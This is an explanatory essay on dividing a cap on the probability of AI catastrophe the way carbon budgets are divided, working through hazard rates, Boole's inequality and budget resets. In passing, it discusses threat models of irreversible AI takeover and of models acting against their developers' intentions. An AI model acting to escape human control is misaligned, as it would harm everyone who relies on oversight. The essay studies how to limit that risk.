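# Dividing a cumulative AI catastrophe risk the way carbon budgets are divided

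## What is being compared, and who has compared it?

A remaining carbon budget is the net carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping global warming below a stated limit with a stated probability. Because it is finite, governments and researchers argue over how to divide it among years and countries. A few writers have proposed treating the risk of an AI catastrophe similarly, by capping its total probability and dividing the permitted risk among years and developers. Developers here are organisations, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that train frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day).

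A catastrophe here means an irreversible, very large harm from AI, such as permanent loss of human control. An AI risk budget is a ceiling on the total probability of such a catastrophe from all developers over a stated period. The comparison with carbon budgets is attractive because in both cases many contributors share one limit. It is also open to doubt because a probability, unlike a tonne of gas, is not a physical thing.

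### Why warming depends on the total

Many pollutants clear quickly. If a city bans coal stoves, the smoke is gone within days. Last winter's smoke doesn't affect how much the city can tolerate this winter, so it makes sense to limit smoke per day or per year.

With carbon dioxide, by contrast, warming rises almost in proportion to the total amount people have ever emitted. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021), from the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, gives a best estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. Emissions accumulate because the gas lasts. According to the IPCC, land and ocean took up about 56 percent of each year's emissions over the past six decades. The rest stayed in the air, and a good part of it will still be there centuries from now, so each year's emissions add to what earlier years left behind.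 The relationship is close to a straight line partly by luck, because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, but land and ocean also absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne as the total grows.

The date and place of an emission therefore hardly matter. A tonne from a German power station this year and a tonne from an Indian steelworks in 2040 add about the same amount to eventual warming. A limit on temperature also implies a limit on total emissions, and the IPCC derives its remaining carbon budgets from this proportionality. If 300 billion tonnes remain and one country emits 30 billion, everyone else has 270 billion left, whether or not they had a say. Halving emissions would only slow the approach to the limit. Warming from carbon dioxide stops when net emissions reach zero, and Piers Forster of the University of Leeds, an IPCC author,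 says in Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* that the evidence for this is robust.

A carbon budget is defined "with a stated probability" because nobody knows exactly how much a tonne of emissions warms the planet, as the width of the range above indicates. A budget that gives a two-in-three chance of staying below a limit is therefore smaller than one that gives an even chance. Whichever probability is chosen, countries divide tonnes, whereas an AI risk budget divides the probability itself and has no underlying physical quantity.

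### Probabilities and hazard rates

A probability of catastrophe is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance of the catastrophe happening within a set period. No instrument measures it, and the existing figures are judgements. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover as an illustration. The figure covers 18 months of unrestrained development, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group says it is highly uncertain.

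A single risk figure for a whole period does not show when the danger arises or who contributes to it, and anyone dividing a budget has to know both. The usual tool for this is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use the same idea when they state the chance that someone who has reached 80 will die within the year.

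In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies it to AI, using a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, or about 11 percent. This is slightly lower than 0.12 because the sum counts the later months' risk even if a catastrophe has already happened.

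Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between two sources of hazard. State hazard accumulates with time spent at a capability level, because a model in use keeps getting chances to act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard accumulates with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. A developer therefore adds to the total hazard both by running its existing models and by building more capable ones.

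If several developers could each cause the catastrophe separately, their hazard rates add, much as the emissions of several countries do. Three developers at 0.005 a month each have a combined rate of 0.015. Each developer controls only its own pace, so one that shut down completely would still face a rate of 0.010 from the other two.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this situation. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the commercial stakes of every lab, but each lab, when choosing its speed, counts only its own share of the hazard that the speed adds. With three labs, the race covers in 18 months a stretch of development that would take 69 months under a common rule. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. These numbers are weak evidence about actual companies,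 because the 18 months is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project and the 69 depends on other assumed inputs. The reasoning about incentives assumes only that the harm is common to all labs and that going faster benefits the lab that does it.

Hazards need not add up across developers, though. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms under one common hazard, which depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond a safety threshold. The threshold represents something like the state of AI safety research, and it rises at a fixed rate. In this model, a trailing firm adds nothing to the danger until it overtakes the leader. The leader still cannot hold down the total risk alone, because the follower can overtake it if it pauses, but there is no obvious way to divide that total between the two firms. Carbon differs because the second-largest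 emitter warms the planet no matter what the largest one does. Any scheme of shares therefore depends heavily on whether AI risk is more like Gan's sum or Fudenberg and Koh's hazard, which depends on the leading firm.

### Why anyone wants a number

Much work on AI safety proceeds without naming an acceptable level of risk. Testers look for dangerous behaviour, and developers fix what the testers find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) objects that such testing can miss serious failures and gives no rigorous guarantee. It proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, produced from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification,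 or puts a bound on the probability that it does.

A bound on a probability is of little use without a threshold to compare it with. In the formal definition, the specification assigns the system a value between 0 and 1, and the system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in "some permissible set". No theorem determines what belongs in that set. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode "societal risk criteria", which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. They mention one such criterion already used in engineering, a limit on how many accidents of a given size may happen per year.

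The "per year" is part of the threshold. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, the same authors note, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. Neither figure is meaningful without the time period. The period matters even more for AI, because errors in the world model compound, so the same proof gives a weaker guarantee over a longer run. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is 99 percent over a hundred steps and 37 percent over ten thousand.

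A guarantee needs a harm threshold and a time horizon. Someone must also decide how to divide the tolerable risk among developers, because each guarantee covers one system while the tolerable risk is set for society as a whole. Suppose a public body sets a tolerable probability of 1 percent over ten years, and ten developers each field a system with a sound guarantee of 1 percent over the same period. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 percent, more than nine times society's limit, even though every developer has met the standard. To hold the total at 1 percent, someone must give each developer a smaller limit, though the mathematics does not require the ten limits to be equal.

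Most safety regulators do not have to divide a total allowed risk among the parties that create it. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, a figure that the AI Futures Project cites for contrast with its own, much laxer numbers. The FAA does not have to ration flight-hours among airlines, because the rest of aviation survives a crash and investigators can learn from it. After an irreversible catastrophe, regulators would have no chance to tighten the rule. That is the main reason for wanting a cap on total risk as well as a standard for each system. A cap raises the question of how to divide it, which climate negotiators also face.

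### Who has drawn the comparison

Little has been written directly on this comparison. Anyone who wants it in detail has to work most of it out, using climate policy for the rules for dividing a total and research on AI risk for how the total risk behaves.

The earliest version is *Risk Contracts*, a pseudonymous forum post of September 2016 subtitled "A Crackpot Idea to Save the World". It proposes tradable contracts that would limit the risk of destroying the world as emissions permits limit carbon dioxide. Each holder starts with a budget of 5 × 10^-12, subtracts the risk of each action, and must give part of the budget to any new intelligent agent they create. One commenter immediately raised two objections that remain serious: such probabilities, unlike emissions, are hard to measure, and a person who survives a gamble still has a whole future to lose.

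The fullest mapping is Delegation Risk's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, a page on a website about the risks of handing tasks to people or machines. It gives an AI parallel for each of the main ways of sharing out carbon, such as grandfathering (shares in proportion to past use) and equal shares per person, and for trading and verification. Its author, Ozzie Gooen, leads the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a forecasting nonprofit, according to his profile at the Foresight Institute. The page deserves little weight as evidence because Gooen wrote the site in a few days with substantial help from the AI model Claude, and Delegation Risk's *About This Site* carries a warning that some details may be hallucinated. The site also uses a different unit of risk, the probability of each harm multiplied by the damage, so a frequent small loss and a remote disaster can draw on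 the same budget.

In a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Joel Christoph proposed carbon-style permits for computing power. Developers that demonstrate better safeguards would need fewer permits. Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm". The scheme would cap computing power, one contributor to the risk, without specifying the probability of catastrophe.

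The AI Futures Project comes closest to actually dividing a risk budget, though it doesn't use that term or mention carbon. Its example rule would keep each company's existential risk below 1 percent per month, as judged by third-party assessors. The group reached that figure by spreading a total risk of about 40 percent for the whole transition over three companies and the months involved.

Several other works use the same vocabulary for narrower purposes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a developer's risk tolerance as a budget that the developer may "spend", for example by allotting more to coding ability than to something else. *CENTRY* (2026) sets separate maximum risks for the datasets, hardware and models within an AI system. Both divide a total within one organisation or product, where a single manager can settle the shares, so they avoid the dispute among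 rivals that makes carbon budgets hard to divide.

One permit scheme, proposed by Bornstein and Bedi (2026) in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would cap the computing that companies use to serve AI models to consumers, to encourage efficiency and save energy. Another, called "Plan A", would cap the production of robots and computing power and sell tradable permits to the highest bidder. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses it as a way of spreading income. Computing power appeals to these writers because regulators can count it. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept that advantage but consider the computing power used in training a very imperfect proxy for risk, which should not be the sole basis for deciding whether a dangerous activity may go ahead.

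## How is the total fixed, for carbon and for AI risk?

Climate scientists calculate the remaining carbon budget from a temperature limit and a chosen probability of staying below it, but there is no such calculation for an AI risk budget.

### The papers behind the carbon budget

Climate targets used to limit the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air or the yearly rate of emissions. Three papers from 2009 argued for limiting cumulative emissions instead. Allen, Frame and colleagues (2009), in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, ran simple models of the climate and the carbon cycle through many different emission paths. Peak warming depended on total emissions and hardly at all on their timing or peak yearly rate. A trillion tonnes of carbon (3.67 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide) most likely led to 2°C of peak warming, with a 5 to 95 percent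 range of 1.3 to 3.9°C. The central estimate equals 0.54°C per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is slightly above the IPCC's current figure of 0.45°C and within its likely range.

Damon Matthews and colleagues reached the same relation by a different method. They combined global climate models with historical data and found a simple linear relation between total emissions and temperature, according to *A new measure of global warming from carbon emissions* (2009), a news release about the work. Their paper, *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions*, builds on earlier modelling in which a tonne of carbon dioxide caused the same warming however much was already in the air, and the warming from a single burst of emissions stayed roughly constant for decades to centuries.

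Malte Meinshausen and colleagues estimated the risk of exceeding 2°C of warming for different emission totals. The risk would be 25 percent if people emitted 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050, and 50 percent if they emitted 1,440 billion tonnes, according to *On the way to phasing out emissions*, the announcement by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Of the three papers, theirs is the most relevant to AI because it makes the total depend on how much risk of failure people will accept.

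### The calculation, step by step

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, recalculate the budget every year with the IPCC's method. In words, the formula is:

remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − expected warming from other gases − warming after emissions stop) ÷ warming per tonne − correction for feedbacks

One limit on warming is 1.5°C above the average for 1850–1900. Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.24°C on average over the decade 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26°C. Forster and colleagues expect methane, nitrous oxide and other substances to add 0.10°C, so 0.16°C remains for carbon dioxide. Some of the 0.10°C comes from cleaner air. Burning coal and oil releases tiny particles called aerosols, which on balance cool the planet, and this cooling fades as people burn less.

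The next term is the zero emissions commitment, the warming that would still arrive after net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. Climate scientists' best estimate of it is zero, so the 0.16°C does not change. Dividing that by the warming per tonne (the transient climate response to cumulative emissions), which is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, gives about 356 billion tonnes.

The budget of 356 billion tonnes starts from the middle of the decade, because a ten-year average represents the decade's midpoint. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025. Correcting for feedbacks, such as carbon escaping from thawing permafrost, subtracts another 7 billion. These rounded inputs leave about 136 billion tonnes, while Forster and colleagues publish 130 billion. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, 130 billion would last a little more than three years.

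The difference between 136 and 130 is small enough to come from rounding. Each hundredth of a degree in the numerator changes the budget by 22 billion tonnes, or half a year of emissions. The likely range for warming so far is 1.0 to 1.5°C, and at the top of that range no budget would be left.

The 0.10°C for other gases also depends on the assumption that policy will cut methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide by about four fifths between 2020 and 2050. Depending on how well governments control these emissions, the carbon dioxide budget could be larger or smaller by around 200 billion tonnes, which is more than the entire present budget for 1.5°C.

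### Choosing a chance of failure

The 130 billion tonnes give an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Other choices give very different totals, counted here in billions of tonnes from the start of 2026:

| Limit | 33% chance of staying below | 50% | 67% | 83% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 210 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 1.7°C | 650 | 500 | 390 | 300 | 250 |
| 2.0°C | 1,310 | 1,050 | 860 | 690 | 600 |

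These figures from Forster and colleagues vary along each row because the warming per tonne is uncertain. To be safer, a government has to plan for more warming per tonne than there will probably be. The top of the IPCC's likely range is 0.63°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with roughly an 83 percent chance that the true value is no higher. With 0.63 in place of 0.45, the 0.16°C allows only about 254 billion tonnes. Subtracting the same 220 billion as before leaves 34 billion, close to the 30 billion in the table.

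The choice of column depends on values as well as physics. Rogelj (2021), in *A deep dive into the IPCC’s updated carbon budget numbers*, identifies at least two normative choices in any carbon budget: the level of warming to avoid and the chance of avoiding it. Raising the chance of staying below 1.5°C from 50 to 90 percent cuts the budget to 10 billion tonnes, while raising the limit from 1.5°C to 2°C makes the even-chance budget eight times larger.

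The percentages cover uncertainty about how the planet responds immediately to emissions, but not about what happens after emissions stop. The IPCC estimated in 2021 that the latter uncertainty could raise or lower the budget by 420 billion tonnes. When Forster and colleagues include it, along with uncertainty about other gases and feedbacks, some budgets for a high chance of staying within a low warming limit are negative. A negative budget means that past emissions have committed the world to passing the limit.

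### How 500 billion tonnes became 130

The IPCC estimated that people could emit 500 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Six years later, the remaining budget was 370 billion tonnes lower. According to Forster and colleagues, emissions accounted for about 250 billion tonnes of the fall. The rest, nearly a third, came from scientists revising their estimates. The largest revision, about 100 billion tonnes, came from updated models in which aerosols have a larger cooling effect, so their decline would expose more warming. Newer emission scenarios lowered the budget by about 10 billion tonnes, and a slightly higher estimate of warming so far lowered it by a few tens of billions more. These parts are approximate.

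Revisions can also enlarge the budget. The news report *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years* gives the previous year's estimate as 130 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2025. The world then emitted about 42 billion tonnes, but the estimate stayed at 130 billion. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory*, estimated human-induced warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. A difference of two hundredths of a degree in estimated warming is enough to have this effect.

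The largest revision was an increase of about 300 billion tonnes in the IPCC's even-chance budget for 1.5°C between its 2013 and 2021 reports, after allowing for emissions in the meantime. Rogelj attributes this to better methods. Climate models do not reproduce past warming perfectly, and the older method carried their errors into its projections of future warming. The newer method starts from an estimate of the actual warming so far.

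Better knowledge can also enlarge the budget for a better-than-even chance of meeting a target without changing the budget for an even chance. When the IPCC narrowed its range for the warming caused by each tonne of CO2 in 2021, the even-chance budget did not change, but the budget for a 67 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C grew by about 50 billion tonnes.

### Overshoot and carbon removal

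Human-induced warming stood at 1.37°C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27°C a decade. On that trend, Forster and colleagues expect it to reach 1.5°C around 2030. Overshoot means passing a temperature limit and later coming back below it. Coming back requires people to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit, for example by growing forests or by capturing the gas and storing it underground. In the IPCC's two lowest emission scenarios, emissions reach net zero around 2050 or later, and net removal follows.

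According to the IPCC, removing a tonne of carbon dioxide lowers the amount in the air by about as much as emitting a tonne raises it, or by up to 10 percent less. If warming reverses in the same proportion, undoing 0.1°C would take about 220 billion tonnes of net removal, more than five years of present emissions. Forster and colleagues warn that this symmetry is less reliable when the excess is large.

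Some of the damage would remain even if temperatures came back down. The IPCC says sea level would take centuries to millennia to reverse course, even with large net removal of CO2. People can therefore exceed a carbon budget and later reverse some of the effects, but only partly and at great expense.

### What would fix a total for AI?

Delegation Risk describes the global carbon limit as "science-based" and the acceptable total of AI risk as a "policy decision". The carbon limit is also partly a policy decision, because governments choose the temperature limit and the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Climate science then converts those choices into tonnes. A ceiling on the probability of an AI catastrophe needs no such conversion, because the number people choose is already the total.

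A conversion would need a counterpart to warming per tonne, such as the hazard added by each unit of computing power or each month of operating a model. That figure is unlikely to be stable, because the danger of a training run, unlike the effect of a tonne, probably depends on how capable existing models are and how well developers understand them. A run in 2030 could be safer than one of the same size today if safety research has advanced, or more dangerous if better algorithms produce a stronger model from the same computing power. A developer can also switch a model off, unless someone has copied it, whereas a tonne keeps warming the planet for centuries.

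Some other terms in the carbon formula do have counterparts for AI risk. The deduction for methane and other gases corresponds to a deduction for developers whom the scheme can't reach. Suppose a group of governments caps the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent, which allows a cumulative hazard of about 0.010. If they expect developers outside their control to add 0.004, only 0.006 is left for their own. As with methane, the deduction is a forecast of what others will do, and the budget shrinks if they add more than expected.

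A carbon budget also has to account for any further warming after emissions stop. For carbon dioxide, the best estimate of this warming is zero, which simplifies the calculation. The AI counterpart is the state hazard that models already in use would keep adding if every developer stopped training. It would be zero only if developers also shut those models down or could show that running them was safe. A ceiling that covers several years has to leave room for this hazard.

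Choosing a ceiling directly would have precedents in other industries. A report on AI risk thresholds by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, looked at nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, where government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's benefits against the harm it could do. The same method could produce a ceiling for AI, but people who disagree about the benefits, or about how bad a permanent loss of control would be, would arrive at different numbers. The total of about 40 percent behind the AI Futures Project's example rule is a judgment of this kind, and no experiment could show that it is more correct than a total of 20 percent.

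Climate policy offers little guidance on how much total AI risk to allow. Governments discuss carbon budgets with a one-in-three or even a one-in-two chance of failure, odds that would be alarming for an AI catastrophe. A carbon budget fails when warming passes a chosen temperature limit, and a world at 1.51°C is barely worse off than one at 1.49°C. An AI risk budget, by contrast, limits the probability of the catastrophe itself.

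Governments also have time to respond if a carbon budget turns out to be too large. Rogelj points out that an even chance of staying below the limit can mean that in half of all cases governments will have to tighten their policies over the coming decades to stay below it. An AI regulator might not get a warning early enough to do the same.

### If estimates of the danger change

The temperature limit stayed at 1.5°C while the carbon budget fell from 500 to 130 billion tonnes. A ceiling on the probability of AI catastrophe could likewise stay fixed while new estimates of the danger change how much development it allows. Those estimates could change a lot. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton once gave a probability of catastrophe similar to the 10 to 25 percent given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,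 but now puts it above 50 percent.

Suppose the ceiling is again 1 percent, and assessors judge that all developers together add a hazard of 0.05 percent a month. The ceiling then allows about 20 months of work. After 15 months, the assessors double their estimate to 0.1 percent a month. If the hazard has only just risen, because the latest models are more capable, about two and a half months remain. If the assessors conclude that the hazard was this high all along, developers have run a risk of about 1.5 percent and passed the ceiling about five months ago without knowing it.

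Climate scientists face a milder form of this problem because they can start each new calculation from the warming measured so far. AI assessors have no comparable measurement. In the example, the chance of getting through the first 15 months without a catastrophe is 99.3 percent at the lower rate and 98.5 percent at the higher one. Assessors who see no catastrophe in that time therefore learn almost nothing about which rate was correct or how much of the budget developers have used.

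The developers also could not make up for the excess afterwards. Removing carbon dioxide from the air can bring net emissions below zero, but a hazard rate can't be negative, because it is a probability per unit of time. Safety research can bring future hazard close to zero, just as cutting emissions can for future emissions, but it can't undo past hazard, so the cumulative hazard over the period can level off but never fall. Most breaches would look harmless. If developers ran a 3 percent risk under a 1 percent ceiling, there would still be a 97 percent chance of no catastrophe, and a 3 percent chance of permanent harm.

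This is a reason to hold part of an AI risk budget in reserve from the start. Delegation Risk recommends a safety margin when setting a cap, and the example suggests how large that margin might need to be. If the regulator had allowed developers to use only half of the 1 percent, they would have had to stop after ten months. Even at the doubled rate, they would have run a risk of about 1 percent by then. Holding back half would not have been enough if the first estimate had been too low by a factor of three.

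## Does the probability of catastrophe add up the way carbon dioxide does?

Probabilities of catastrophe don't add up the way tonnes of carbon dioxide do. If one country emits 30 billion tonnes and another emits 20 billion, the atmosphere receives 50 billion. But two independent 50 percent risks of catastrophe give a total risk of 75 percent, because in a quarter of cases both would have led to the catastrophe, which can happen only once. Hazard does add up like tonnes, so anyone dividing an AI risk budget should divide hazard and convert the total into a probability at the end.

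### From hazard to probability

The formula 1 − e^(−H) comes from multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of catastrophe in a short interval Δt is about λΔt, so the chance of avoiding it is about 1 − λΔt. Avoiding catastrophe for a whole year means avoiding it in every interval, so these chances multiply. As the intervals get shorter, the product approaches e^(−H), where H is the sum of all the λΔt terms. The probability of catastrophe during the year is therefore 1 − e^(−H). Only the sum enters the formula, so it doesn't matter whether the rate changes during the year or which developer contributes to it.

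To divide a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, a regulator first converts it to a cumulative hazard. A probability P corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − P), so a ceiling of 1 percent allows a total of 0.01005. Split equally among five developers over ten years, that gives each developer about 0.0002 per year, or a chance of about one in 5,000. Any other division with the same sum would also meet the ceiling.

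Dividing the 1 percent itself by fifty gives practically the same answer. When the risk is small, the cumulative hazard exceeds the probability by about H²/2, which is only 0.005 percentage points for a hazard of 0.01. The gap grows quickly as the risk gets larger:

| Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 86% |

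A hazard rate can exceed 1. In Gan's scenario of AI development at full speed, it reaches 1.20 a month by the end, and a month at that rate would carry a risk of about 70 percent. The AI Futures Project's example figures are also large enough for the difference between adding hazards and adding percentage points to matter. If three companies each add a hazard of 0.01 a month, their total risk reaches 40 percent after 17 months, but someone who added up percentage points would stop them after 13.

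A commenter on *Risk Contracts*, the 2016 post that proposed tradable risk permits, made the same point with Russian roulette. A player who spins the cylinder before every pull has a one in six chance of dying each time. Over seven pulls these chances add up to 7/6, which is impossible for a probability. The actual chance of dying is 1 − (5/6)^7, or 72 percent. The commenter also complained that the amount deducted from the budget would be 7/6 if the pulls were counted separately but 72 percent if they were counted as one event. The post's author replied that the difference is negligible for small probabilities. That is true, and counting in hazard removes the problem for large ones too. Each pull has a hazard of 0.182, so seven pulls have a total hazard of 1.28, and the formula gives 72 percent however the pulls are grouped.

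### If several developers could fail together

AI developers use similar training methods and may overlook the same flaw, so their failures may not be independent. A regulator who doesn't know how the risks are related can still rely on Boole's inequality: the probability of at least one of several events is never greater than the sum of their individual probabilities. The total risk counts the probability of each possible future with a catastrophe once, while the sum of the developers' risks counts it once for every developer that causes a catastrophe in that future. The sum can therefore overstate the total risk but can't understate it.

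Control engineers use this inequality to split one limit on risk into several. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) replaces a single limit on the chance of violating any constraint with a separate limit for each constraint. The separate limits can differ, as long as they add up to no more than the original limit.

The more that failures overlap, the more the sum of their probabilities overstates the total risk. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) works through the possibilities for vehicles and obstacles, and the same arithmetic applies to five developers with a risk of 0.2 percent each. If no two of them can fail together, the total risk is 1 percent. If their failures are independent, it is 0.996 percent. If a single flaw would make all five fail together, it is only 0.2 percent,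 and four fifths of the budget goes unused. Correlation can make a divided budget stricter than intended, which delays benefits, but it can't push the total risk over the budget.

The same paper gives an example of why a planner might want unequal limits. A racing driver wants to finish quickly with at most a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a wall. Leaving the same margin everywhere would meet the limit, but a better driver keeps well away from the wall on the straights and goes close only at the corner, where it saves time. An AI risk budget could likewise allow more risk where the benefit is larger.

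Risks also overlap over a long mission, because a vehicle in trouble at one step will often still be in trouble at the next, and adding up the risk at each step counts the same failure repeatedly. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, point out that limits on each step become very strict when a mission has many steps. If the risks are summed, a vehicle must be 99.999 percent safe at each of 1,000 steps to be 99 percent safe over the whole mission.

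This problem does not arise for an irreversible catastrophe if assessors count only its start. It can begin in only one year, so the probabilities for separate years, all judged from today, add up exactly. If the chance is 10 percent in each year, given that the catastrophe has not already begun, today's probabilities for the first three years are 10, 9 and 8.1 percent. They sum to 27.1 percent, which equals 1 − 0.9^3.

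Boole's inequality has two conditions that are easy to miss. The individual probabilities must be correct, because a sum of underestimates is itself an underestimate. They must also cover every way the catastrophe could happen, including ways that involve more than one developer.

### Does a survived risk still count?

The most serious objection to treating risk like carbon came from the same commenter. Emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air and keeps warming the planet, but a risk does no further harm once people have survived it. In the commenter's example, someone plans on Thursday to drive to a cinema on Friday, and the trip looks like a small additional chance of dying. By Saturday the driver is home unharmed and has a full allowance of risk again. If this is right, an AI risk budget refills whenever the catastrophe fails to happen.

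The post's author denied that the budget refills, because it counts the share of possible futures lost. In the author's example, pulling the trigger in Russian roulette destroys one sixth of the player's possible futures. A player who hears a click is in the remaining five sixths, but the loss was real when they decided to pull the trigger. The commenter replied that a survivor still has the whole future ahead, and that if one pull was worth it, another might be too.

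The two differ in the date from which they judge the risk. Someone approving a ten-year plan wants to know the probability that it will end in catastrophe, which includes the risk from all ten years. Five years later, if no catastrophe has happened, only the risk from the remaining five years matters.

Wang and Gros analyse a version of this problem in which a controller replans partway through a mission. Suppose a regulator approves ten years of AI development under a risk ceiling of 1 percent, with the hazard spread evenly. After five safe years, the remaining plan carries a risk of about 0.5 percent. If the regulator then allows another 1 percent for the second half, the total risk judged from the start rises to about 1.5 percent. Under Wang and Gros's rule, the new plan must keep at least a set fraction of the old plan's chance of finishing safely. A fraction below one lets the controller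 take more risk, but only if the first plan was safer than it had to be, not just because the mission has survived so far.

They also prove that a plan which meets the limit at the start keeps, on average, at least the required chance of finishing safely. The chance can still fall below that level at a particular moment. For instance, an AI programme could comply in its first year and be in an unusually dangerous position in its fifth because someone has stolen a model.

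A planner who follows the refilling argument without limit, resetting a 1 percent budget every year, accepts about a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a century, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. Each year's risk looks equally modest, but the planner might never have agreed to the total if they had seen it at the start. The blog post *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* distinguishes risk per unit of time from cumulative risk.

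Never resetting the budget causes the opposite problem. Over a billion years, a ceiling of 1 percent would allow a hazard of about one in a hundred billion a year, which would rule out almost anything. The rule can also give poor answers much sooner. Suppose developers have used up the whole 1 percent in ten years, and a new AI system would then add a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe but cut the risk of an equally bad pandemic by 2 percentage points. A planner who never resets the budget has to refuse the system, even though it would make people safer and the planner would have accepted it in the first year.

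Decision theorists have argued over a more general form of this problem. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, restate Peter Hammond's theorem that, under mild conditions, people must maximise expected utility if they follow through on their original plans and choose at each later point without regard to how they got there. This means that they give every outcome a value, weight it by its probability and choose the option with the highest average.

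A planner with a fixed ceiling doesn't choose in this way, because the ceiling doesn't depend on the benefits of taking the risk. Such a planner therefore can't both disregard past risks and keep to the original plan. Disregarding past risks leads to the yearly reset, which breaks the plan, while keeping to the plan requires counting risks that no longer threaten anyone.

The economist Mark Machina defended people who count risks they have already survived. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he writes that for such people a survived risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than irrelevant. Gul and Lantto find this a compelling reply to Hammond, though they think the most extreme cases depend on fairness in handing out things that can't be divided, and may matter less for a theory of rational choice.

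However, an AI risk budget exists in large part to divide risk fairly. Suppose one developer uses its entire share in the first year, nothing goes wrong, and it asks for another. Its rivals, who faced the same danger and have used none of their own shares, could reasonably object that it has already had its turn.

### Could planners do without a budget?

Planners who maximise expected utility don't need to fix a total risk in advance. They compare the benefit of each further step with the risk it adds, and the total risk follows from those choices. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) gives a simple model of such a choice. Using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance a year of ending humanity, and the planner decides how many years to use it.

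In this model, the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. Society should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the ratio of those two rates. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and death takes away more. It rises faster if extra consumption loses its value more quickly. With logarithmic utility, that value falls slowly, so society should run the AI for 40 years, which increases consumption 55-fold and carries a 33 percent total risk of extinction. In two cases where utility levels off faster, society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent, or after 2.4 years, at 2 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio falls to five,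 which is below the current value of a year of life, so society should stop at once in all three cases.

Jones describes the annual risks as "completely made up", so none of these totals is a recommendation, but they show how much the acceptable total depends on values and on the size of the hazard. The planner in this model ignores past risk when deciding whether to continue. With logarithmic utility, the cumulative risk is 18 percent after 20 years, and the planner continues because people are not yet rich enough for it to prefer stopping. A 1 percent budget would have ended the programme after one year.

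Stopping also has dangers, which a budget for AI risk alone leaves out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens superintelligent AI to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal disease. Having survived an earlier operation is no reason to refuse the patient another. In Bostrom's simplest case, people have an average of 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 if it is launched successfully. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If successful AI gave people an average of only 60 more years, the threshold would be one third.

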